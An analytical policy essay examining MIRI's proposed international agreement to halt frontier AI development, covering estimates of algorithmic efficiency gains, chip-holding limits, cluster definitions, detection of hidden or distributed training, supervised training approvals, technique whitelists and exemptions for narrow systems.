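The threefold rate covers only pre-training and comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and co-authors, who fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho acknowledges Parker Whitfill's serious criticism of that paper. Ho and co-authors had assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time, which could have made the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

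Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k log F + b

where k measures how much capability extra compute buys and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since the models in each generation shared a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a developer could reach the same capability with less compute by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

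The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of about four and the Llama 3.1 models about 20, and the full range runs from one (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models that used the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to nine.

On their scale, if a compute limit stayed fixed while research continued, capability at constant compute would rise by about 0.3 units a year. The difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was 0.56 units, so developers who kept within the limit could still make an improvement of that size about every two years.

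Scher used a more direct method, also in December 2025. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, he identified the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to them. At the median score, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average across the scores, using weights he chose, gave nearly 60-fold. After considering other evidence, he settled on an estimate of about 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

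His results for individual scores range from twofold to about 30,000-fold. The highest comes from a score that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, with a very large amount of compute, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less. The result is so high because Grok 3 was an inefficient starting point, not because methods improved that much in a week.

Shah, who also co-wrote Ho and colleagues' paper, at first argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model drove Scher's results. Scher removed both and got 16 and 44 instead of 16 and 57, and Shah accepted that he had been wrong. He still thinks the method overstates progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also shift some of the cost from training to inference.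 But Shah agrees that a factor of three is too low for the kind of progress Scher measures.

Later estimates of the yearly efficiency gain still differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of two to six. Ho's essay for Epoch AI, which includes progress in post-training, gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pools four estimates to get about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli is mainly interested in the cost of running models, and the estimate he considers most relevant measures how fast the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science test has fallen. At his pooled rate, work that needs 16 chips today would need about one in three years.

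### Catching up and moving ahead

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues measure the contribution of better methods to progress at the frontier. They left out models they knew to be distilled from larger ones, whereas Scher included them.

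Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the language model BERT's abilities for about 3 percent of its training compute. MIRI's agreement leaves existing models running, so someone with a small cluster could use them as teachers. In that respect, Scher's faster rates describe a halt well.

But a small model that learns from a larger one mainly catches up with that larger model. Fast catch-up means that 10^24 FLOP will soon be enough to train a model as capable as the best models of 2025, which MIRI was willing to leave running anyway. The halt aims to prevent systems better than any existing one, and the 60-fold rate is a poor guide to when 10^24 FLOP will be enough to train one.

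Catch-up still matters because it determines how soon small groups can train models that governments consider too dangerous to release, and because it lowers the starting cost of any secret effort to go further. Negotiators would need separate estimates for catch-up and for the frontier, and both are so uncertain that a limit chosen today could stay reasonable for as little as one year or as long as five.

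### What happens to the rate under a halt

All these estimates come from years in which companies kept enlarging their training runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that some of the measured progress in methods may be a result of that growth, because certain improvements help only in large runs. If so, a cap on the size of runs would slow that progress, and the cap would take longer to go out of date.

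Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models, measured how much efficiency fell, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they had not tested might add less than another tenfold, which would keep the total for small training runs below a hundredfold.

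Most of the rest appeared to come from the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Its advantage over the older design grew with the size of the run, from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. At the compute levels of 2023, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data together accounted for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

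These results are only weak evidence that a low limit would last longer than the table suggests. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about large models extrapolate the trend to runs 100,000 times larger. MIRI's ban also starts at 10^24 FLOP, so permitted runs would be large enough to benefit from most of these improvements.

A cap could also slow the discovery of new methods. A University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Researchers under a halt could not lawfully run tests that large.

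Improvements in data may be harder to stop. Ho thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from cleaner text, data written by other models and better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. He notes that capabilities kept rising over the previous year although training compute grew little, which fits this explanation better than one based on larger runs. A research ban that covered only algorithms would not stop these improvements. MIRI treats secret data research as a danger, but it is difficult to separate from permitted work, because a firm that cleans text for a permitted translation system uses many of the same skills.

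The rates in the table apply if research continues, so how fast the limits go out of date depends heavily on MIRI's research ban. Barnett thinks governments would need some restriction on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He expects that governing AI through compute would become infeasible if progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

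Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. A similar discovery during a halt would make two chips about as useful as 16 had been, perhaps with little warning.

They propose enforcing the ban through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett expects that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes.

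An imperfect ban could still be useful. If the compute needed for a given capability took four years to fall threefold, instead of one, the 16-chip allowance would take ten years to shrink to one chip instead of two and a half. If the compute needed would otherwise fall tenfold a year, the ban would have to slow progress by a factor of about eight to give the same ten years. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades. For the allowance to take 20 years to shrink to one chip, the compute needed could fall by only about 13 percent a year, compared with 67 percent at the threefold rate.

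## Chip holdings too small to be monitored

MIRI's proposal would limit unmonitored chip holdings to 16 H100-equivalents so that a banned run on them would take too long to be a serious danger. This works fairly well for the main training ban but poorly for the lower limits.

### From a chip limit to a training limit

The length of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the number of useful operations the chips complete each second. On MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, 16 H100s together complete

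16 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At this rate they reach the supervision threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, the post-training ban at 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, and the training ban at 10^24 FLOP in two years.

Scher and colleagues consider two years long enough to make a banned run "somewhat impractical" on undeclared chips. This only delays the run, since the agreement could last for decades and the owner may keep the chips running.

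The chip limit protects the post-training ban much less. Even with eight chips, the lower limit that MIRI has considered, someone could break the ban in five months. For that to take two years, the allowance would have to fall to 1.6 chips, roughly the capacity of 5 to 16 ordinary PCs. That is close to the home computers that MIRI wants to leave alone. Governments therefore could not enforce the post-training ban through the chip limit alone and would have to rely on other evidence.

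With the same two-year margin, a threshold regime could leave 160 chips unmonitored under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, or 1,600 under a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

### What counts as a covered cluster

The agreement uses the term "covered chip cluster" for any set of chips that the owner must declare and open to monitoring. The original definition sets a limit on computing rate and lists three ways separate chips can count as one cluster.

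The limit on computing rate is 16 H100-equivalents, or 15,840 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Only sets of chips above this rate are covered, so a set of exactly 16 H100s is not covered. Chips that use different number formats are compared by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 therefore gets the same score at 8-bit and 16-bit precision, although it performs twice as many operations per second at 8-bit.

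Chips in the same place count together even if no cable connects them. One of MIRI's examples is three servers in one building, each with eight H100s. The definition doesn't mention ownership, so two firms that each keep 12 chips in the same rented building might together have a covered cluster without knowing it. A final treaty would need a rule for such cases.

Chips in different places count together if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. This is slower than the connections inside AI data centres but faster than almost any internet connection to a home or ordinary office. A university with two eight-chip servers in one building would be within the limit. If it bought a third server for a building across the campus, whether it had to declare all three could depend on the speed of the campus network.

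Finally, chips count together at any distance and any connection speed if their owners have networked them to work on the same task. This clause forbids joint training over slow connections, which the other tests would miss. It is also the hardest to apply, because inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing as well as count them and measure cables.

### Moving the larger clusters

States would have 120 days from the agreement's start to find all covered clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. The list would include each cluster's location, chip types, serial numbers and connections, and states would update it at least every 90 days. States could not split a cluster to bring it below the limit. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

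Owners would still own their chips. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where it is and have monitoring equipment installed, but the owner of a cluster with fewer than 1,000 would have to move it to a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could encourage the move with cheap electricity, or offer to buy the chips.

The appendix to the agreement gives a slower timetable than the 120-day rule. States would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of between 16 and 100 chips would take up to two years. Because most computing power is in large sites, Scher and colleagues expect states to register most chips quickly and most clusters much later. They acknowledge that a staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips.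 As a precedent, they cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

For chips below the limit, states have a weaker duty to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when someone assembles a new cluster. The commentary applies this to sales of more than one H100-equivalent. The drafters considered but rejected a register of all such chips and sales, partly because they expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once states have catalogued the clusters.

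The treaty articles are stricter than the commentary. One article requires 14 days' notice and official approval for any planned transfer of AI chips, with no minimum number. Another requires officials to track every new AI chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. Barnett also describes a regime where only monitored data centres receive new chips. Read literally, these rules would stop anyone from buying a new AI chip for a small private holding. The stock of chips in such holdings would then shrink as they wore out, which Scher and colleagues say typically takes a few years. If small buyers could still get new chips, as the commentary seems to assume, small holdings would remain a problem for inspectors for as long as the agreement lasted.

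### What inspectors can find at each size

The table below lists MIRI's judgements about finding clusters and the time each cluster would need to break the training ban. The power figures are scaled from an estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | How hard to find, according to MIRI | Planned registration |
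|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 MW | 2.8 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 120 kW | 117 days | Possibly quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 19 kW | 2 years | "Likely to be challenging" | Year 2 |
| 1 | 1.2 kW | 32 years | Not attempted | Never |

The middle rows are the most worrying. A site with 1,000 chips could break the ban in less than two weeks. MIRI isn't sure anyone could find it, and the timetable allows only ten days. Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same site would need more than three years to reach the limit. A low limit therefore makes hidden sites dangerous at sizes that inspectors could mostly ignore under the higher threshold.

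Scher and Thiergart think 5,000 H100s use too little electricity for it to be a useful sign of a secret data centre. They compare the 6 megawatts required to the consumption of about 5,500 American homes. Yet 5,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. Many legitimate data centres are also at least that large. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and more than 80 percent of the electricity that data centres used at the time was for work other than AI.

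More efficient chips would make detection even harder. Computing per watt was improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a given amount of computing would need a tenth of the power after five years. MIRI's agreement bans research into more efficient AI chips partly for this reason.

The means of detection also change with size. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for finding sites with 10,000 chips, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no help at 100. For clusters near the limit, the methods they rate as very useful to foreign inspectors all depend on documents or on people willing to talk: compulsory declarations, supply-chain records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers.

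That is less of a problem when the offender is a private group, because its own government has police powers and a reason to use them. But if a government is hiding chips from a rival, that same government makes the declarations. The United States would then have to rely on what it could learn inside China by other means, and vice versa.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. They count fewer than 20 plants necessary for making AI chips, so a small inspectorate could cover all of them. This would do much to control future supply, but it cannot locate chips manufacturers have already sold.

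### How many chips might be missing

Barnett reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. Neither he nor Scher and colleagues say how many chips are elsewhere.

Even a reliable figure for the percentage of chips located could give false comfort, because the danger depends on how many chips are missing rather than their share of the total. Suppose the world had ten million H100-equivalents and governments located 99 percent of them. Anyone who brought the remaining 100,000 together could perform a banned run in under three hours.

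The closest available figure is a 2025 estimate by Scher and colleagues that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Many of these chips may be in large data centres that intelligence agencies already know about, so the estimate is of little use for judging small holdings. But the tenfold range suggests that governments would begin a halt with poor records of where many existing chips are.

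Barnett adds that states expecting a halt might stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres. He thinks negotiators could reverse such a refusal with enough political will, since the chips would still be in a limited number of places. He warns that the spread of large numbers of chips among many owners may be effectively irreversible.

### When small sites work together

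Distributed training means training one model on chips at several sites linked by ordinary networks. If enough sites take part, their combined computing can exceed any FLOP limit while each site stays within its own allowance. The agreement forbids this because the chips work on the same task, but an inspector who visits one site may see nothing unlawful.

The drafters knew of the problem and expected slow connections to make such training impractical. Research has weakened that assumption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites evidence that large-scale training can now run on about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need, and reports growing doubts that network restrictions are an effective safeguard.

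In April, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledged a loophole in its cluster definition and amended the definition. A set of chips now also counts as a covered cluster if its accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, totals more than 1,280 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have exactly that amount.

During training, chips have to hold a model's parameters and other working data in memory, so a site with little memory can handle only a small model or a small part of a large one. The new memory limit makes no difference to an owner of H100s, who reaches the speed and memory limits at the same number of chips. For a chip with the same speed and twice the memory, the new limit would halve the allowance from 16 to eight.

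MIRI claims that the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model across unregistered sites and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. Both figures are rough, because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried. The added cost would probably not stop a government. In their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart thought a state determined to cheat could easily afford a 30 percent penalty for spreading its chips over several sites, and a doubling may be affordable too. The increase in sites is more useful, because each additional site needs equipment and staff and is another place where the project could be discovered.

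MIRI announced the amendment before releasing the research behind it. The full report appears to be Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026). It concludes that distributed training could defeat a limit on computing rate alone, and recommends adding memory limits, chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection.

The amendment makes cheating harder but does not limit the combined size of cooperating sites. Some critics think no rule of this kind can succeed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes the most sceptical position to Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing infrastructure in general. The paper also warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

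Mueller's objection does more damage to a near-total halt than to a threshold regime. Distributed training threatens both, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would be much harder to keep secret than one of 10^24. It needs about a hundred times as many chips to finish in the same time, even before any loss of efficiency. MIRI's agreement also bans research into distributed training methods, which could slow further progress, but methods already published would remain available.

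### Why finding chips proves little

If an agreement permits small holdings, finding chips does not prove a violation. If states had banned all but a trivial number of AI chips, an inspector who found a dozen H100s running in an office basement would have evidence of a violation. Under MIRI's agreement, the owner may keep them there and run existing models or train small ones. The inspector would have to show that the chips were working with others elsewhere, or that they had trained a model beyond 10^22 FLOP without approval. MIRI recognises that someone who secretly collected many small sets of chips could deny wrongdoing if inspectors discovered one set.

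A register of individual chips, which MIRI decided against, would help here. Owners could keep small holdings without monitoring, but an unregistered chip would itself be a violation, so inspectors would no longer have to prove what it had computed. Every laboratory and small firm that bought a powerful chip would have to tell the government, which seems a modest burden compared with on-site monitoring. A register is probably the cheapest way to strengthen the agreement at this scale, but it would not reveal whether registered chips were working together.

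Without such a register, inspectors would start with sales records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of them from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server companies such as Dell and Supermicro. Officials could compare the sales with the clusters owners have declared and investigate the difference. Domestic authorities would see complete records, but foreign inspectors might get only samples. The method works less well near the limit, because a sale of eight chips is unremarkable. The records also may not show who holds the chips after the buyer resells them.

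Whistleblowers could report hidden chips or illegal training that the records miss. The agreement protects employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who do so, along with their families. It voids confidentiality contracts that would prevent such reports, offers anonymous reporting channels and requires states to grant asylum or humanitarian protection. The drafters also considered paying informants, but feared that governments would see this as rewarding citizens for betraying their country.

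MIRI argues that an illegal distributed project would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit them, so its organisers could never be sure that nobody would talk. This is persuasive for a frontier-scale model, but a run only slightly above MIRI's proposed limit would need a much smaller operation, with fewer people who might report it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start soon, but think their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are.

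A state with a specific suspicion can request a challenge inspection, an on-site visit at short notice. The host country must grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. MIRI says the United States and China could also inspect sites at random, but the text of the agreement requires credible information about dangerous activity and the consent of the whole Executive Council. Either country could use its council veto to block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but it would not show what was inside the building.

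The agreement also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the council changes the number. That may be enough to investigate a few suspected data centres, but it is far too few to search small holdings, most of which would presumably be lawful. It would make sense to use one on a small site mainly if the inspection could expose a larger network, for example through purchase records or evidence of communication with other sites.

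Technical monitoring helps little because inspectors can attach devices only to chips they have found. Baker and colleagues designed their verification system to cover computations that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid monitoring smaller users. They treat the search for hidden data centres and large dispersed collections of chips as a separate task that relies on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Interviews fail if people can lie convincingly, and intelligence findings are hard for other countries to check.

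### The privacy cost of a lower limit

If the memory limit proves insufficient, Barnett sees several options, all of which would intrude further into ordinary computing. Governments could lower the number of chips that owners may hold without monitoring, which better training methods may make necessary anyway. They could ask internet providers to look for data transfers that suggest distributed training, but this would mean examining the traffic of many innocent customers and might still miss a competent adversary. Or they could leave the search to intelligence agencies.

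The intrusion would be greatest if people could effectively pool consumer hardware, such as gaming graphics cards, for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart warn that preventing this could cause major privacy problems. They expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice an attempt to combine very large numbers of home computers. This is a reason not to monitor households in advance, though relying on such detection gives less assurance than inspecting a declared data centre.

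The agreement doesn't yet specify how much consumer hardware it covers. It lists graphics processors among AI chips and says the term may include hardware that people can repurpose for AI, but leaves the precise definition to an annex. If the annex included gaming cards, a shop would need official approval under the rule on transfers before selling a gaming PC.

The present limit of 16 H100-equivalents is roughly the capacity of 50 to 160 ordinary PCs, so under the co-location test a large internet café could count as a covered cluster and have to move its computers to a declared data centre. At a limit of eight H100-equivalents, the same could happen to a room with 25 to 80 PCs. Exempting consumer cards would spare these businesses, but inspectors would then have to accept a large stock of unmonitored hardware and trust that nobody could combine it effectively.

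## Supervised training and exemptions for narrow systems

MIRI's agreement allows training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only with approval and supervision. For some narrow systems, the treaty's technical body can make approval the default or lift the ban on larger runs.

### One run from application to finished model

Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a translation model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

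6 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP

On 1,000 H100s, at the speed MIRI assumes, the run would take three and a half days and cost roughly $300,000.

Canada would have to report the run to the technical body before it starts. According to Scher and colleagues, the report must include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. Officials could check the estimate with the formula above. They could also calculate the most computation the chips could perform by multiplying their number by their top speed and the planned running time. Because 5 trillion tokens are too many for people to read, officials would presumably search the data with software and read samples. They may refuse the run if the company gives them too little access.

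An American and a Chinese inspector then visit the data centre. Both must approve the run in writing, and either can demand changes. They also check that the code uses only training methods on a whitelist that the technical body maintains. The company can agree with the technical body beforehand on small changes it may make during training, and it reports each one it makes.

Once training starts, the technical body may monitor it and request the final model and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If it finds worrying abilities or behaviour, it can pause the run or a whole class of similar runs. The body may also test new models to decide whether the compute limits need updating. MIRI would keep the details of those tests secret by default.

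The power to pause a run is useful only if testing is faster than training. On 100,000 chips, the translation run could in theory finish in under an hour, before anyone had tested a checkpoint. To prevent this, inspectors could approve the run only on a smaller cluster or with scheduled stops for testing.

The procedure has no deadline and no list of acceptable reasons for refusal, and 30 days of silence no longer counts as approval. Article IV of the earlier draft let the agency extend the 30 days as often as it liked, but countries could appeal against excessive delays. Under the amended agreement, the United States and China can each retaliate if the other blocks its companies unfairly. But Canada has no inspector and no seat on the initial Executive Council, so its company would depend on two governments whose own firms may sell translation software. A deadline and a short list of grounds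 for refusal would protect such companies without weakening the safety check.

### How many runs need approval

No public source counts all training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The best substitute is Epoch AI's data on published models. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of March 2024, including 21 from 2022 and 42 from 2023. It put the number above 10^22 in the hundreds, so at least about 120 were between 10^22 and 10^23.

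Some of the 81 were above MIRI's ban limit. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses a narrower Epoch dataset and gives 2023 figures of 54 models above 10^23 and 19 above 10^24. The 35 models between those thresholds were in the upper part of the supervised range. If these figures are running totals, as the paper's forecasts are, only 14 of the 35 were new that year.

*CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a student's analysis of Epoch's files, reports about 491 models in the file for large-scale models, which Epoch defines as those above 10^23 FLOP. This is 410 more than two years earlier, or about 205 a year. MIRI's count of 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 suggests that 20 to 55 of each year's additions were over the ban limit. Around 150 to 180 a year would then need supervision, although some may be older models that Epoch found late. If the range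 from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP adds at least as many, inspectors would face 300 or more published models a year.

The true workload would be larger, because Epoch AI's data is sparse at this scale. Kumar and Manning warn that models near 10^22 FLOP are unlikely to be notable enough for the dataset they used. Malik found no compute figure for 57 percent of the entries in Epoch's main file. Epoch considers its "likely" estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten, so a model it lists at 5 × 10^21 FLOP may still have needed approval.

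The data also covers models, but the agreement regulates training runs, and a company may make several failed attempts before it publishes a model. Each attempt above 10^22 FLOP would need approval. A run of that size costs only about $10,000, which many university groups can afford. But a halt would reduce demand for new general models in this range, since people could keep using better existing ones.

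Even several thousand applications a year would not require a very large staff. If 3,000 runs a year each occupied one American and one Chinese inspector for two weeks, they would need about 270 inspectors in total. Finding people who can recognise a new training method in unfamiliar code would be harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A halt would put many of them out of work, and governments could hire some as inspectors.

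A threshold regime would handle far fewer models than the halt. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, including 48 that appear that year. The regulator could also let training begin before finishing its review, while inspectors under the halt would have to approve every run in advance.

### What the technique whitelist can reveal

The whitelist keeps new methods out of permitted runs and helps enforce the research ban. If inspectors find an unlisted method in a company's code, they have evidence that somebody did banned research. The list would cover network designs, training algorithms, and ways of spreading work over many chips and of selecting and generating data.

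Inspectors are most likely to notice methods that appear in the training code, such as a new network design. New data methods would be harder to detect, because inspectors see the finished dataset but may not learn how the company made it. A company could use a secret technique to write better practice problems and then submit them as ordinary training data. If Ho is right that much recent progress came from better data, the whitelist would miss an important part of the research the ban is meant to stop.

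The whitelist would also not cover improvements from combining approved methods more skilfully. It does not apply to prompting or other methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged. Developers could also test new ideas in runs below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone.

A developer has little reason to propose a technique for the list unless it is better than those already approved, but the technical body has reason to refuse it if it is much better. The application would describe the technique to the technical body, which must share what it learns with the United States and China. Honest developers might therefore reveal their best ideas to both governments and still be refused permission to use them.

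### Trade secrets and private data

Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training site. The technical body must also log access to sensitive data and prevent copying. Scher and colleagues want these rules to protect health records, banking data, trade secrets and classified information.

Another article appears to undo some of this protection by requiring the technical body to pass all information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The report on a run includes the training code, and a checkpoint is a working copy of the model. Read literally, the agreement would give both governments the Canadian company's code and any checkpoint the technical body had requested. Reviewing the material at the training site might avoid this, but a final treaty would have to specify which rule prevails.

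The earlier draft protected companies everywhere better, because the agency would have shared information about a declared run only if it found a violation. But American and Chinese officials would have had to trust the agency's judgement. The amended agreement lets them check for themselves.

American export law could also hinder inspections. A US company needs a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreign person, even inside the United States. If the rules covered its training code, the company could not show the code to a Chinese inspector until the US government granted a licence or changed the rules.

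### What the exemptions allow

Besides self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, the technical body can exempt any activity that its head considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes the decision. The agreement sets no compute limit for exempt runs. If a run would normally need approval, an exemption can create a presumption that inspectors will approve it. The whitelist rule has no exception for exempt systems, so a carmaker would apparently still have to use approved techniques.

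Research on specific applications needs no exemption, but a team would still need approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. The amended agreement also restricts less research than the earlier draft. Article VIII of that draft covered any improvement to frontier methods that would make models more capable or more efficient. The amended version covers training methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing required. This permits more harmless research, but officials would have to decide how large an improvement counts as significant.

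The technical body could place American and Chinese auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research. Under *Article IX* of the earlier draft, the auditors would have come from the international agency. An auditor who sees a team's daily work can judge its purpose better than an inspector who reads one application, but only a limited number of organisations could have an auditor.

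### What makes a system narrow

The agreement lists examples of narrow uses but does not define a narrow system. Officials could judge a system by its purpose, training data, design, outputs or tested abilities, but the same system can count as narrow by one criterion and not by another.

The table applies them to three cases. AlphaGo Zero is a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017. Galactica is a language model trained for both general language tasks and biology. Rahman and colleagues estimate that each took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, so under the agreement both would have needed at least supervision. The third case is a hypothetical driving system that a carmaker builds by further training gpt-oss-120B, an existing general model.

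| Test | AlphaGo Zero | Galactica | Driving system built on gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Narrow: playing Go | Disputable: language and biology | Narrow: driving |
| Training data | Narrow: games against itself | Broad | Driving data added to broad data |
| Design | Reusable for other games | Reusable for other text | Reusable for other tasks |
| Outputs | Moves on a board | Text on many subjects | Driving commands, if the carmaker blocks text |
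| Likely abilities | Go | Broad | Driving, plus much of the original model's knowledge |

AlphaGo Zero is clearly a narrow system, but its method is more general. DeepMind soon used the same approach to master chess and shogi. Officials could reasonably allow someone to train the program and still restrict research into the method.

A model's declared purpose is a poor guide to what it can do, as Galactica shows. Its developer could honestly apply for an exemption to support biology research, but the model would also handle general language tasks. Officials could not rely on the model's design to decide either, because the same kinds of model can process both human language and biological sequences. Rahman and colleagues classify some models that predict protein sequences as language models.

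The driving system's base model predates the agreement, so the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training applies. If the carmaker needed 3 × 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the run would be illegal without an exemption, even though the carmaker could use 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train a new driving model from scratch with ordinary approval. The exemption clause mentions the 10^24 limit but not the lower one for post-training, so a final treaty should make clear whether exemptions can cover post-training above that lower limit.

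The limit gives the carmaker a reason to start from scratch, which may be good for safety because the new model would not inherit broad knowledge from an older one. But if a system is built on a model that people may already run, such as gpt-oss-120B, officials may not need to prove that the result is narrow. Inspectors could instead check whether the extra training improved the model's general abilities by giving it the same tests before and after. This is easier than deciding whether a system is narrow, though the tests could miss an ability that nobody thought to look for.

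One reader of MIRI's draft suggested three other tests. Under the first, developers would have to name a specific task, and predicting text would be too broad. Under the second, regulators could ban a system if other researchers could copy it into another field and it worked well there. Under the third, they could ban a system if testers could use it for certain forbidden tasks. AlphaGo Zero would pass the first test but probably fail the second, and the driving system might fail the third because of its base model. MIRI replied that it did not yet have good answers about the details.

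Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* applies its strictest approval process only to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. A capable self-driving car could avoid that process because it is not general, and Galactica might avoid it because it does not act on its own. These categories depend less on a developer's stated purpose for a system, but someone still has to measure autonomy, generality and capability. At the start of a halt, regulators could not count on the science of measuring intelligence that *A Narrow Path* plans for a later phase.

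### Whether exemptions are worth the disputes

Exemptions would preserve some of AI's benefits and give hospitals and carmakers less reason to oppose a halt. Safety researchers may also need to train a model further to find out whether it has dangerous abilities.

Scher and colleagues' defense of numerical limits is also an argument against exemptions. They argue that numbers prevent disputes over vague terms, and cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Rival inspectors can agree that a run used 2 × 10^24 FLOP and still disagree about whether the resulting model is a medical tool. Scher has also acknowledged that harmless AI activities are difficult to distinguish from dangerous ones.

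Companies would have an incentive to describe general models as medical or scientific, and the technical body would face pressure to agree. Governments could also exploit the categories. For example, the exemption for self-driving vehicles does not distinguish between taxis and armoured vehicles. If the United States and China disagreed about such a case, the Executive Council would arbitrate, but those two countries are its only initial members. Either could veto the exemption, which would protect against abuse but might also block useful systems for political reasons.

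These disputes would matter less under a threshold regime than under a halt. Kumar and Manning note that it is unclear whether the EU would treat image and video generators as general-purpose models. If the EU misclassified one, it might impose extra duties on a harmless model or spare a risky one from them. Under a halt, a wrongly granted exemption could let a developer train a general model far above the limit meant to prevent superintelligence.

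The case for exemptions above 10^24 FLOP depends on how many narrow systems need that much computing. Of the 81 large models that Rahman and colleagues identified, only seven used no language or text data. Image recognition, which Scher and colleagues consider obviously safe, had only one model near the frontier of training compute at the time. These figures are old and incomplete, and robotics companies often keep their training details secret. Still, the figures suggest that most narrow systems could stay below the general ban's threshold.

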